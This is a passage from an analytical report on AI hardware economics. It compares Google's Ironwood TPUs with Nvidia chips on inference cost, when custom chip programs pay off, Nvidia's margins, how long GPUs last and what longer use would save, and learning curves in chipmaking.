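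In *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) tested Ironwood and Blackwell chips running Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion parameters, in 8-bit arithmetic. Each request had a prompt of about 8,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and an answer of about 1,000. The table gives the cost per million tokens, counting both prompts and answers. The Ironwood costs include Google's markup for an outside buyer.

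| Response speed | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens per second for each user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Median response time of 20 seconds | $0.098 | $0.106 | $0.132 |

Ironwood gives 1.2 times as many tokens per dollar as a B200 in the first row and 1.1 times as many in the second. Its largest advantage came at 20 tokens per second for each user, where it produced 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96% more than the B300. It was only 5% faster than either chip there, so almost all of the advantage came from its lower hourly cost. Users waited an average of 5.4 seconds for an answer to begin on Ironwood, compared with 3.8 on the B200 and 2.4 on the B300.

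At median response times of around 30 seconds, the B200 was cheaper. Nvidia's chips also lead on 4-bit work, which Ironwood can't do natively. The tests in the table left out Nvidia's best setup, a GB300 rack that processes prompts on some chips and generates answers on others. In the middle range of response times, that rack did about 30% more work per dollar than Ironwood, even when Ibarra and colleagues priced Ironwood at Google's internal cost. Google also splits the work this way for its own models, but the software for outside customers didn't fully support it yet. SemiAnalysis expects the gap to close within months.

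Results from a single model are also limited evidence, especially when Google picked that model as its starting point and spent hundreds of engineering hours preparing it. Other models may fit the chip less well. Ironwood multiplies matrices on a grid of 256 by 256 cells, and if a matrix is narrower than the grid, the remaining cells multiply zeros. In Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, the matrices used for attention (the step that relates each token to earlier ones) are 128 wide in one dimension, so that step can use at most half of the grid. In OpenAI's gpt-oss, the width is 64, so attention can use at most a quarter. Nvidia's chips work in smaller tiles and lose little on such shapes. A company that designs both its models and its chips can avoid the problem, which is one reason custom chips suit their owners better than they suit the general market.

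### When designing a chip pays

A design program costs roughly the same whether the company makes ten thousand chips or a million. The number it needs to make is:

> break-even volume = fixed cost of the program ÷ saving per chip

Suppose a company's custom chip cost $6,400 to make, the same as a B200, and its partner took a gross margin of 50%. The company would pay $12,800 per chip instead of $30,000 for a B200. If the chip were as fast as a B200, the company would save $17,200 per chip.

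A slower chip saves much less, because it still needs a full share of the server, building and electricity. The calculation that gave a break-even price of $11,500 for a rival chip 30% slower than the B200 gives about $23,800 for one 10% slower. A chip that costs $12,800 therefore saves $11,000 if it is 10% slower than the B200 and $4,900 if it is 20% slower. If it is 30% slower, it costs more per operation than buying from Nvidia.

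The next table shows how many chips are needed to recover the cost of the program. The costs are illustrative, and the largest is half of the $10 billion or more that Nvidia reportedly spent on its recent designs.

| Cost of the program | Same speed as a B200 | 90% of the speed | 80% of the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | 29,000 | 45,000 | 103,000 |
| $1 billion | 58,000 | 91,000 | 205,000 |
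| $2 billion | 116,000 | 181,000 | 411,000 |
| $5 billion | 291,000 | 453,000 | 1,030,000 |

A 100-megawatt data center holds about 57,000 accelerators of this kind, so its owner could barely recover the cost of a $1 billion custom-chip program if the chip were as fast as Nvidia's. A one-gigawatt site holds about 575,000, which would be enough to recover even a $5 billion program with a chip 90% as fast as Nvidia's. Google is well past this scale, since the 2.2 million v6e chips implied by its 2025 spending have the combined peak speed of about 900,000 B200s.

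The partner's margin matters as much as the size of the program. If the partner took 65% instead of 50%, the chip would cost $18,300, the saving at 90% of the speed would fall to about $5,500, and the break-even volume would double. If only half of the designs reached production, each successful one would also have to cover the cost of a failed program. Patel and colleagues describe Microsoft's custom chip program as struggling, so Microsoft's cloud earns more ordinary returns from renting out other companies' chips.

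Software is another fixed cost. Anthropic runs its work on four kinds of accelerator and has built its own system to assign jobs among them. This took "years of significant investment", according to the company's stock market prospectus (cited in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

A price cut by Nvidia could also erase the savings from custom chips. If Nvidia's gross margin fell to 60%, the B200 would sell for $16,000. A custom chip of the same speed would then save only $3,200, and a $2 billion program would need 625,000 chips to break even. A custom chip with 90% of the B200's speed would save nothing. Custom chips are attractive largely because Nvidia's margin is so high.

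### How much of the saving is margin?

A custom chip can also be cheaper because it is simpler or uses less energy. For example, Patel and colleagues report that Google's TPU v6e has twice the peak speed of the TPU v5p, while using similar silicon area, the same generation of TSMC's process and significantly less power. Google achieved this by enlarging the grids that multiply matrices from 128 by 128 cells to 256 by 256. This is a gain in operations per joule, so further gains of this kind would stop once energy efficiency reached its limit.

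According to Bernstein's figures, an Ironwood system draws 80 kilowatts and holds 64 chips, or 1,250 watts per chip. A GB200 and its share of the server and network use about 1,740 watts. At Epoch AI's site, power-related costs are $2.39 a year for each watt of computing equipment, which works out to roughly 34 cents an hour for each Ironwood chip and 47 cents for each GB200.

After allowing for its slightly lower speed, Google pays 38% less for an operation on Ironwood than it would on a GB200:

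> (1.03 ÷ 0.9) ÷ 1.84 ≈ 0.62

Google's Ironwood performs 1.6 times as many operations per dollar as the GB200. If Ironwood needed as much power per operation as the GB200, its hourly cost would rise by about 9 cents and the ratio would fall to 1.5. So energy efficiency explains only a small part of Google's advantage.

The 1.5-fold gain still includes some savings from simpler hardware. Google connects TPUs directly to their neighbors in a three-dimensional grid, which needs fewer switches than Nvidia's network. Such savings could continue after energy efficiency stops improving, but they don't come from lower profit margins, and Nvidia could in principle copy some of them.

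We can isolate the effect of Nvidia's margin by keeping the B200's design and changing only the seller. If the chip cost $12,800, plus $1,000 for its share of a design program, the owner would get 1.4 times as much computation per dollar as at Nvidia's price. If the partner took 65%, the owner would get 1.2 times as much. A company with its own chips can probably get 1.2 to 1.5 times as much computation per dollar by avoiding Nvidia's margin. An outside customer benefits less because Google adds its own markup. The test results imply that an Ironwood costs an outside buyer about $1.21 an hour, 17% more than it costs Google.

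These gains come from avoiding Nvidia's profit margin, which would also shrink if Nvidia lowered its prices. If Nvidia cut its margin enough to make the B200 1.4 times cheaper to own per operation, a company that already got a 1.4-fold gain from its own chips would lose its advantage, though its own costs wouldn't change. Together, custom chips and lower Nvidia prices can't save the market as a whole more than Nvidia's margin.

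### Who uses custom chips in late 2026

Much of the computing for the leading AI models already runs on custom chips. Google trained Gemini 3 entirely on TPUs. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and Forlini reports that it also uses AMD's GPUs. Amazon has built Anthropic a large cluster of Trainium2 chips in Indiana. In April 2026, Anthropic expanded its agreement with Google and Broadcom to include about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity starting in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware.

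Google began selling TPUs directly in 2026 but still keeps most of them for itself (Ghoshal, 2026, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*). TPUs now run in Meta's own data centers (Tom's Hardware, *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*). OpenAI also intends to buy some, but the final terms weren't known in October. By November, Google had nearly 100 TPU customers and had released four new TPUs within a year (刘晓洁, 2026, *谷歌加速挑战英伟达？一年连发四款TPU*). The cloud company Oracle plans to rent out TPUs from 2027. Google has also released TorchTPU, which lets TPUs run programs written in PyTorch, the most common framework for AI research, without the programs being rewritten. This should make it easier to switch from Nvidia, though getting the best speed still requires code written for TPUs.

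Morgan Stanley expects direct TPU sales of $84 billion in 2027 and $108 billion in 2028 (정 (2026), in *TPU 사업, 경쟁사 2배"⋯구글클라우드, AI 칩 사업 키운다*). The 2027 forecast is about a fifth of what Nvidia's data center business would earn in a year if it continued at its October-quarter rate.

Companies with access to custom chips also keep buying Nvidia's. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of computing capacity from SpaceX through 2029, all on Nvidia's GPUs. Cost per operation alone doesn't easily explain this. Anthropic needs more capacity than any single supplier can deliver. Forlini also reports that Anthropic sees a risk in relying on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it and could put their own needs first.

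### Has competition lowered Nvidia's prices?

Nvidia seems to have given its largest customers better terms without cutting its prices. Patel and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips because it could credibly threaten to switch to TPUs, even though it had not yet used any. They also argue that Nvidia prefers to invest in AI companies because lowering prices would reduce its gross margin and alarm investors. The 30% appears to count such investment as a discount. Nvidia gets shares in return, so the true discount is smaller unless the shares turn out to be worthless.

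Published prices and margins show no sign of a price cut. According to *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (Ford and King, 2026), some of Nvidia's biggest customers learned in August 2026 that servers with its AI chips would cost over 15% more. Nvidia reported that its gross margin for the October quarter was 1.4 percentage points higher than a year earlier, and that its data center revenue had more than doubled.

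Competition may still have kept Nvidia from charging even more. SemiAnalysis reported that the price of a one-year H100 rental had risen 40% from its low in October 2025 and memory prices had risen sixfold, while Nvidia and TSMC had barely reacted. Nvidia may have held back because big customers had an alternative or because it wanted to protect long-term relationships, and the price data can't separate these explanations.

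Nvidia has also invested in several smaller cloud companies, including CoreWeave, Nebius and Crusoe, and Patel and colleagues argue that these companies therefore have a strong incentive not to install competing chips. To host TPUs outside its own data centers, Google has turned to Fluidstack, another small cloud company, and to former cryptocurrency miners that already have grid connections. Google has promised to cover Fluidstack's data center rent if Fluidstack can't.

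Stronger price competition would probably require a larger supply of custom chips. While components are scarce, Google can't make enough TPUs to replace most of Nvidia's sales. Google also has little reason to undercut Nvidia by much, since it can sell each TPU at a price just low enough to persuade the buyer to adapt its software to run on TPUs.

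## How long do accelerators last, and what would longer use save?

Large technology companies write off AI servers over five or six years, but the GPUs inside them rarely break in that time. Owners retire working chips mainly because newer ones do more with the same power, so they could keep chips much longer if energy efficiency stopped improving. Using the servers and networks at Epoch AI's one-gigawatt site for 15 years instead of five would give its owner about 1.6 times as much computation per dollar.

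People often confuse three meanings of a chip's lifetime. Its physical life ends when it breaks and can't be repaired at a reasonable cost. Its economic life ends when it is no longer worth running. Its accounting life is the number of years over which the owner's accounts spread the purchase price. A longer accounting life raises reported profits in the early years, but it doesn't change what the owner paid or how much work the chip does.

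### What company accounts assume

| Company | Life of servers in 2025 accounts | Most recent change |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6 years | Up from 4 |
| Alphabet | 6 years | Up from 4 |
| Meta | 5.5 years | Up from 4, in steps |
| Amazon | 5 years for some servers | Down from 6 |

In 2025, Amazon shortened its estimate of how long its equipment would last, while Meta lengthened its own. Amazon cited the fast pace of AI. It also retired some equipment early, which added $920 million to its depreciation in the last quarter of 2024, according to Deep Quarry, a financial newsletter. Meta's change was expected to lower its reported depreciation by $2.9 billion in 2025.

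According to SiliconANGLE, cloud companies moved to a six-year server life when chips were improving more slowly and Amazon had found enough different uses for older servers to keep earning money from them. Slower progress has therefore lengthened server lives once already. SiliconANGLE expects Nvidia's faster releases to bring GPU lives back down to about five years.

Some investors think even five years is too long. The investor Michael Burry estimates that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, contrasts this with the view of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Rajgopal argues that even if old chips still work, the accounting may be wrong and the investment may not have paid off.

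Brightman, whose analysis Fortune (2026) describes, also argues that chips' true lives are much shorter than companies assume in their accounts. He treats a chip as obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its purchase cost, running cost and cost of capital. That is a reasonable test of whether buying the chip was a good investment, but a poor test of when to switch it off. The owner has already spent the purchase price, so the chip is worth running as long as it earns more than its running cost and there is no better use for its place.

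How depreciation is spread over the years may be a bigger problem than how many years it covers. In *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, Zeoli (2026) gives the example of an H100 bought in 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network. At the rents of the time, it earned $32,500 after running costs in its first year and $14,700 in its third, and Zeoli expects about $12,000 in each of the next three years. Spreading the $40,000 evenly over six years gives a charge of $6,667 a year, which makes the early years look too profitable even if six years is the right depreciation period.

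### How often GPUs fail

Replacement records from working clusters suggest that GPUs could last much longer than five years. In *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), Cui, Patke and colleagues studied Delta, a supercomputer in Illinois. For *DumpsterCluster* (2026), Cao, Guo and colleagues built a cluster from second-hand V100s, the generation before the A100, and ran it for a year.

| GPUs | Time observed | Replaced | Yearly rate |
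|---|---|---|---|
| 448 A100s on Delta | 895 days | 4 | 0.4% |
| 608 H100s on Delta | 146 days | 2 | 0.8% |
| 128 used V100s | 1 year | 1 | 0.8% |

Cao and colleagues had stress-tested their V100s and discarded the weak ones, so their failure rate may be a little lower than is typical. The rest of the equipment failed at a higher rate. Two network cards and five of the cluster's 32 CPUs failed. An old server's other parts may therefore wear out before its GPUs do.

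People in this debate often cite a much higher failure rate of 9% a year. It comes from Meta's training of Llama 3, when faults in GPUs and their memory caused 220 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. Zeoli points out that Meta was counting interrupted jobs, and that a restart clears most memory errors. The Delta records support him, since the H100s there had 24 uncorrectable memory errors in the period when operators replaced two of the GPUs.

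*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that 30% of computing hardware wears out each year. That figure comes from the Titan supercomputer, whose 18,688 GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. But *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* describes three rounds of repairs to the whole machine, two for the GPUs' mechanical assembly and one for their circuit boards. Titan shows how much a bad design can shorten GPUs' lives, so it is a poor guide to how long they last in a healthy fleet.

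The evidence on heat is mixed. Titan's GPUs lasted longer where the cooling worked better. But *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found no strong link between memory errors and temperature, power or utilization in 10,693 newer GPUs on three supercomputers. At each site, fewer than 0.53% of the GPUs had an uncorrectable memory error during the study.

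None of these records covers a GPU in its second decade. Failure rates usually start high, stay low for years, then rise as parts wear out, a pattern called the "bathtub" curve. Cui and colleagues found that errors became about ten times rarer after Delta's initial testing and then showed no clear trend, but they followed the A100s for only two and a half years, and Delta's GPUs were busy only 41% to 51% of the time. Zeoli cites a harder test at Oak Ridge, where 27,756 V100s ran at over 80% utilization for five and a half years and only 0.4% had an uncorrectable memory error.

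Cloud companies have kept some GPUs in service for most of a decade. According to Zeoli, Microsoft and Google retired Nvidia's K80 about seven years after its launch, and Microsoft retired the V100 after eight. Google shut down its last P100s in September 2026, roughly a decade after that chip came out. Individual chips were often younger when they were retired, because cloud companies keep buying a model for some years after its launch. Google's head of infrastructure said in October 2025 that seven- and eight-year-old TPUs, the company's own chips, were still running at full utilization.

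### Why owners retire working chips

An old chip is worth keeping if running it costs less per operation than buying and running a new one. The next table applies this test to four chip generations, using their 16-bit peak speeds, rated power and the costs at Epoch AI's site. If a building has spare power and space, the owner pays only for electricity and upkeep, about $1.55 a year per watt at the chip. In a full building, the old chip also takes up power and cooling capacity that a new chip could use, which raises its cost to about $4.70 a year per watt.

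| Chip | Trillion operations per joule | Yearly cost of 10¹⁵ operations per second, spare power | Same, full building |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100, already paid for | 0.42 | $3,700 | $11,300 |
| A100, already paid for | 0.78 | $2,000 | $6,000 |
| H100, already paid for | 1.41 | $1,100 | $3,300 |
| B200, already paid for | 2.25 | $700 | $2,100 |
| New B200, including its purchase | 2.25 | $5,200 | $6,600 |

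Keeping even a V100 is cheaper than buying a B200 if the data center is half empty. When the building is full, a V100 costs nearly twice as much per operation as a new B200, even with the V100 itself counted as free, and an A100 is close to breaking even. This fits what cloud companies have done, since Microsoft has retired its V100s while customers still use A100s.

Replacement becomes more attractive when power is scarce and computing sells for more than it costs. A B200's hardware and network cost about $10.10 a year per watt, and the chip does 0.84 trillion more operations per joule than an H100. In a full building, replacing H100s therefore pays once the yearly rent for 10¹⁵ operations per second exceeds about $12,000:

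> 10.10 ÷ (2.25 − 1.41) ≈ $12 per trillion operations per second

H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). That is about $24,000 a year for the same speed, which would already justify replacing them, but owners can't get enough new chips, and older buildings often can't power or cool the new racks. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that owners rarely dismantle or move a rack once it is running.

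If new chips did no more work per joule than old ones, the difference in parentheses would be zero. The owner would pay for a new chip without getting any more work from the same power, so no rent would be high enough to justify the swap. Owners would do best to keep each chip until it broke, needed expensive repairs or could no longer run the models customers wanted.

### What a longer life saves

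The table spreads the $24.2 billion cost of servers and networks at Epoch AI's site over n years of use at an interest rate r of 7%, using the capital recovery factor, r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ). The site's other costs stay at $2.7 billion a year.

| Years of use | Capital recovery factor | Yearly cost of the site | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.38 | $11.9 billion | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.24 | $8.5 billion | 1.0 |
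| 7 | 0.19 | $7.2 billion | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.14 | $6.1 billion | 1.4 |
| 15 | 0.11 | $5.3 billion | 1.6 |
| 20 | 0.09 | $5.0 billion | 1.7 |
| Forever | 0.07 | $4.4 billion | 1.9 |

Epoch AI estimates a cost of $7 billion a year for a seven-year life, close to the table's figure. Its estimate for a three-year life, $13 billion a year, is higher than the table's, which suggests that it uses an interest rate above 7%. A rate of 9% over five and a half years would also give a factor of 0.24.

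The first extra years save the most. Using the equipment for ten years instead of five saves $2.4 billion a year, and using it for 15 saves only another $0.8 billion. The savings shrink because of interest. Even if the equipment lasted forever, the $24.2 billion tied up in it would cost its owner $1.7 billion a year at 7%.

The saving is therefore larger when interest rates are low. Extending the hardware's life from five years to 15 divides its annual cost by 2.5 at 4% interest, by 2.2 at 7% and by 2.0 at 10%. Lenders may also charge a higher rate on a 15-year loan for chips. Zeoli reports that they currently want loans against GPUs repaid within three to five years.

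### How falling prices raise the yearly cost

The capital recovery factor treats a chip's work as equally valuable every year. While computing keeps getting cheaper, this isn't true, because a chip's fifth year of work sells for much less than its first. Economists use a different formula for equipment whose price is falling:

> yearly cost per dollar of hardware = interest + wear + expected price decline

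Each term is something the owner loses by holding the equipment for a year. The money spent on it could have earned interest elsewhere, some of the equipment breaks, and the rest loses value because the same performance gets cheaper to buy.

Performance per dollar has grown 49% a year, so the price of a given performance has fallen by 33% a year (1 − 1 ÷ 1.49). Suppose that interest is 7% and wear is 5%, well above the failure rate of GPUs alone to allow for the rest of the server. Then:

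> today: 0.07 + 0.05 + 0.33 = 0.45
>
> with stable prices: 0.07 + 0.05 = 0.12

Under the rental formula, the yearly cost of hardware falls by a factor of almost four, from 0.45 of the purchase price today to 0.12 at the plateau. Under the capital recovery factor, it falls by a factor of 2.2, from 0.24 to 0.11, when the chip's life goes from five years to 15. The two figures for today differ more because the rental formula gives the cost of a new chip's first year, while the capital recovery factor gives an average over the chip's life.

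For example, suppose that a chip lasts five years, ignoring wear, and that the price of its work falls by 33% a year. To repay each dollar of its price with 7% interest, the chip has to earn about 44 cents in the first year, then 30, 20, 13 and 9 cents in the next four. Those earnings are worth as much today as five equal yearly payments of about 24 cents.

The example also shows why durability has been worth so little until now. If the same chip lasted forever, it would still have to earn 40 cents in its first year, only 9% less, because its work after year five would be nearly worthless. With stable prices, a chip that lasted forever would have to earn only 7 cents a year, compared with 24 cents for one that lasted five years. Large savings therefore require both longer physical life and stable prices.

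Epoch AI used the capital recovery factor to calculate its figure of $8.5 billion a year, so an estimate that starts from that figure should use the same method. The rental formula would put the site's cost at $13.6 billion today and $5.6 billion at the plateau, a 2.4-fold reduction. Much of that reduction would come from removing a cost that the $8.5 billion never included.

The saving would also take time to appear in rents. Hardware prices could keep falling for years after efficiency stalled, as sellers' profits shrank or production got cheaper. If hardware prices fell by 10% a year, the formula would give 0.22 instead of 0.12. Owners would get the full benefit of durable chips only once buyers stopped expecting next year's chips to be cheaper.

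### What old chips rent and sell for

Rents are one way to test these formulas. If computing gets a third cheaper each year, the rent on a given chip should also fall by about a third each year, until it no longer covers the chip's running cost.

The H100 has followed this pattern only roughly. Zeoli reports that it rented for more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023, $4.77 by mid-2024, $3.60 by early 2025 and $2.75 in September 2026, an average decline of about 29% a year. But the price of one-year contracts has risen since its low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025. The chips were older and faced newer competition, so the rise is a sign of scarcity rather than durability.

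The A100's rent has fallen more slowly, by 18% a year, from $4.10 an hour in 2020 to between $1.02 and $1.58 in 2026. Zeoli puts the cash cost of running one at about $0.40 an hour, mostly for data center space. In August 2026, CoreWeave signed a contract for A100s that runs until 2029.

We can estimate how much of these rents comes from the shortage by working out what the chips would rent for if new ones were easy to get. A B200 costs its owner $1.69 an hour at Epoch AI's site. A cloud company that kept 40% of the rent after covering that cost would charge $2.82. An older chip should then rent for $2.82 times its 16-bit speed relative to the B200, which is 44% for the H100 and 14% for the A100.

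| Chip | Rent in autumn 2026 | Estimated rent without a shortage | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.74 | $1.24 | $0.40 |
| A100 | $1.02–1.58 | $0.39 | $0.40 |

On this estimate, scarcity accounts for more than half of the H100's rent and between 60% and 75% of the A100's. Without scarcity, the A100's rent would only just cover its running cost six years after launch. The H100's rent would reach that point about seven years after launch if it fell by a third each year from now. An economic life of six or seven years is close to what companies assume in their accounts, and probably much shorter than the chips' physical life.

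The estimate slightly undervalues the A100, which runs at 19% of the B200's rate on work limited by memory speed. That would justify a rent of $0.55. Still, the high rents of 2026 are weak evidence about how long chips will stay profitable once supply catches up. Duprey (2026), in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*, uses rents on older chips to argue against Burry. Those rents show that a life of two or three years is too short, but they can't show that six years is right for chips bought today.

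Resale prices are less affected by the shortage, at least for the oldest chips. Cao and colleagues found that a 16-gigabyte V100, which cost $10,000 at launch in 2018, sold for about $170 in July 2024 and $60 in March 2026. A 40-gigabyte A100 had fallen from $12,000 to $1,900. The V100 kept losing value while H100 rents were rising, even though most V100s still worked. Running a V100 at full power for a year uses about $220 of electricity, several times the chip's price. If new chips needed as much energy as old ones for the same work, a used chip in good condition would be worth nearly as much as a new one.

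### What could cut a long life short

The next table shows how the saving from longer use changes if a fixed share of the equipment fails each year and the owner doesn't replace it. The cost columns give the yearly cost of working equipment per dollar of purchase price, at 7% interest.

| Fails each year | Still working after 15 years | Cost over 5 years | Cost over 15 years | Hardware gets cheaper by |
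|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.24 | 0.11 | 2.2 times |
| 1% | 86% | 0.25 | 0.12 | 2.1 times |
| 5% | 46% | 0.27 | 0.14 | 1.9 times |
| 10% | 21% | 0.29 | 0.18 | 1.6 times |
| 30%, as on Titan | Under 1% | 0.42 | 0.37 | 1.1 times |

At the failure rates measured so far, wear barely reduces the saving. Even a 10% annual failure rate would leave most of the benefit of a longer life up to about year ten. But failures affect large training jobs more than this calculation suggests, because one failed GPU can stop hundreds of others. Cui and colleagues simulated a month-long job that needs 608 H100s to run without a break, and found that it would need 5% more GPUs as spares. Restarting within five minutes instead of two hours cut the spares needed to 2%. An aging cluster would need more spares or have to move to smaller jobs.

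With stable prices, replacing a server costs about 11% of its price each year over a 15-year life, so repairs are worthwhile if they cost less than that. Servers and networks cost about $42,000 per accelerator today, so the limit is about $4,600 a year. If hardware cost a third as much, the limit would fall to about $1,500, while technicians' wages would stay the same. Cheaper hardware would therefore make it somewhat less worthwhile to repair old servers and keep using them.

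**New models.** A chip can become unsuitable for new models even if it uses no more energy per operation than its successors. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, V100s produced text with the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 for a small fraction of the cost of new chips. The 70-billion-parameter version doesn't fit on one V100, so they had to spread it over at least 16. At American electricity prices, a million tokens then cost $0.26 over three years on V100s, compared with $0.18 on new B200s and $0.07 on used A100s. The V100s were the most expensive even though these figures leave out the cost of the building and assume an expensive B200, both of which favor the old chips.

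Renters seem to value newer chips for more than their speed. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a rent of $9.52 an hour for the B200 in late November, about 50% more per 16-bit operation than the H100's rent in October. Renters don't pay for electricity separately, so they are probably paying extra for larger memory, faster links between chips and 4-bit arithmetic. Improvements like these could keep making old chips less attractive after operations per joule stop rising.

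Owners can move older chips to easier work, as *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) notes. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that demand for models that anyone can download and run will help keep older GPUs useful. This is possible only while there is enough easy work. If every owner kept chips for 15 years, two thirds of a fleet of stable size would be more than five years old, and old chips would also have to do much of the demanding work.

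**Software support.** Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from its main programming platform in August 2025, eight years after launch. Owners can keep using older versions of the platform, but new models and tools increasingly won't run on them. A 15-year life would need almost twice as many years of support, and Nvidia has less reason to provide it because it earns its money by selling new chips. Companies that design their own accelerators have a stronger reason to keep old ones working, which may help explain why Google's oldest TPUs are still heavily used.

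## Would larger scale and settled designs make chips cheaper?

If Nvidia kept one accelerator design in production for ten years, its development cost could fall from about $2,000 per chip to about $200. That would lower a data center owner's yearly costs by only about 3%. Scale and time can also lower prices as manufacturers waste less with experience, pay off their factories, and face rivals who have learned the same methods. These effects mostly raise yields or reduce profits, so they overlap with the savings from better engineering and lower margins. They also take years, and in 2026 rapid growth was making components more expensive.

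### Spreading the cost of a design

The $2,000 figure divides Nvidia's development spending, which Tom's Hardware reports as $10 billion, by about 5 million Blackwell chips. It may be too high, because the $10 billion could also cover other designs.

Nvidia has also probably sold more than 5 million Blackwell chips by now. TweakTown's *NVIDIA expected to ship 5.2M Blackwell GPUs in 2025, 1.8M in 2026* (2025) reports a JP Morgan forecast of 5.2 million Blackwell chips in 2025 and 7.5 million Blackwell and Rubin chips combined in 2026. In April 2026, TrendForce expected Blackwell to make up over 70% of Nvidia's high-end GPU shipments that year. Together, the two forecasts imply roughly 10 million Blackwell chips by the end of 2026.

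| Sales of one design | Chips | Development cost per chip | Fall in owner's yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for Blackwell | 5 million | $2,000 | – |
| Rough total for 2025 and 2026 | 10 million | $1,000 | 1.6% |
| Ten times Epoch AI's estimate, or ten years at 5 million a year | 50 million | $200 | 2.9% |
| Ten years at 50 million a year | 500 million | $20 | 3.2% |

Interest at 7% would raise the development cost per chip for a design sold for ten years from $200 to about $280, because Nvidia pays for a design before it sells the chips. Sales might also shrink. If the world's stock of accelerators stopped growing and owners kept each chip for 15 years instead of five, they would buy only a third as many each year. A design that would have sold 50 million chips in ten years would then sell 17 million, and its development would cost $600 per chip. Nvidia would also have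 reasons to change a design after energy efficiency stalled, such as new kinds of memory or number formats.

Settled designs could matter more by making it cheaper to compete. Four equal competitors, each with Nvidia's present operating expenses, would have to charge about $16,500 for a B200. If settled designs let each of them halve those expenses, they could charge about $11,750, and a dollar would buy 1.4 times as much computation as today instead of 1.3 times. This gain is part of what buyers would get from lower gross margins, because Nvidia pays for research out of its gross profit.

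The forecaster Ajeya Cotra assumed a larger effect in 2020. *Transformative AI and Compute* summarizes her forecast, in which prices would halve because the industry could spread its research costs over more years, halve again because buyers could spread the price of a chip over more years, and halve once more through economies of scale, specialization and closer optimization. The halving from longer use is close to the 2.2-fold fall in yearly hardware costs from using equipment for 15 years instead of five. The halving from research costs looks too large for accelerators. Operating expenses take about 8% of revenue at both Nvidia and TSMC, so removing them would lower the price of a chip by around a tenth. Prices could halve only if most of the profit that rewards successful research disappeared too.

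### Learning by producing

Manufacturers often find that the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output, the number of units ever made, doubles. This pattern is called a learning curve:

> unit cost = starting cost × (cumulative output ÷ starting output)^(−b)
>
> learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

At a learning rate of 20%, four doublings of cumulative production cut the cost to 41% of its original level. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) traces the idea of learning rates to Wright, who estimated 20% for airplanes. Other early studies pointed to the same rate, but *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) attributes this agreement largely to biased samples.

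In chipmaking, much of the learning shows up as better yields. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) reports that up to 90% of a new chip's early output can be faulty, and that experience can bring that share below 10%. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* finds that the improvement comes from engineers' deliberate work on yields, so a company that cut this work after its process settled would learn less.

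| Source of the estimate | What it follows | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, 1979 | All integrated circuits, 1964–1975 | 28% |
| Irwin and Klenow | Single generations of DRAM, 1974–1992 | 10–27%, average 20% |
| Goldberg and colleagues, own output of one process | Foundry wafers, 2004–2019 | 4.5% |
| The same, plus the supplier's other processes | Foundry wafers, 2004–2019 | 12.4% |
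| The same, plus other countries' output | Foundry wafers, 2004–2019 | 22.3% |

The 28% figure is the most widely quoted, but it combines the effects of learning and smaller transistors. The Commerce Department compared the average price of integrated circuits with their total output. Manufacturers moved to smaller transistors and new designs between 1964 and 1975, and fitting one curve to the whole period counts all those savings as the result of experience. It also counts savings from research that way, which *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* describes as a general problem with simple learning curves.

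Prices per transistor are even less suitable for measuring learning. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *How Semiconductors Save Consumers Money* (2016) reports that from 1996 to 2015, the average price of a chip fell by 2% a year and the average price of a transistor by 36%. At those rates, the number of transistors on an average chip grew by about 53% a year. Over the 19 years, the price of a transistor fell by a factor of about 4,800, while the price of an average chip fell by only about a third.

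Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, separates shrinking from the other causes:

> cost per transistor = processing cost per area of good silicon × area per transistor

Until the mid-1990s, a new process halved the area of a transistor about every three years. The processing cost of a given area of good silicon stayed nearly constant, so shrinking alone made transistors about 21% cheaper each year. These savings were already declining before the latest processes. *Defying Moore* estimates that a transistor costs only 4% less at 3 nm than at 5 nm, because the wafer costs 24% more.

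If transistors stopped shrinking, savings on logic would have to come from the processing cost, which hardly fell for decades. That record may understate future savings, because new processes kept raising the cost of making a wafer, roughly offsetting the gains from better yields and larger wafers. Once processes stopped changing, better yields could lower the price. Larger wafers are less promising, since manufacturers last moved to a larger size around 2002, and the next planned size, 450 millimeters, had still not arrived by 2020.

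### How much learning is left?

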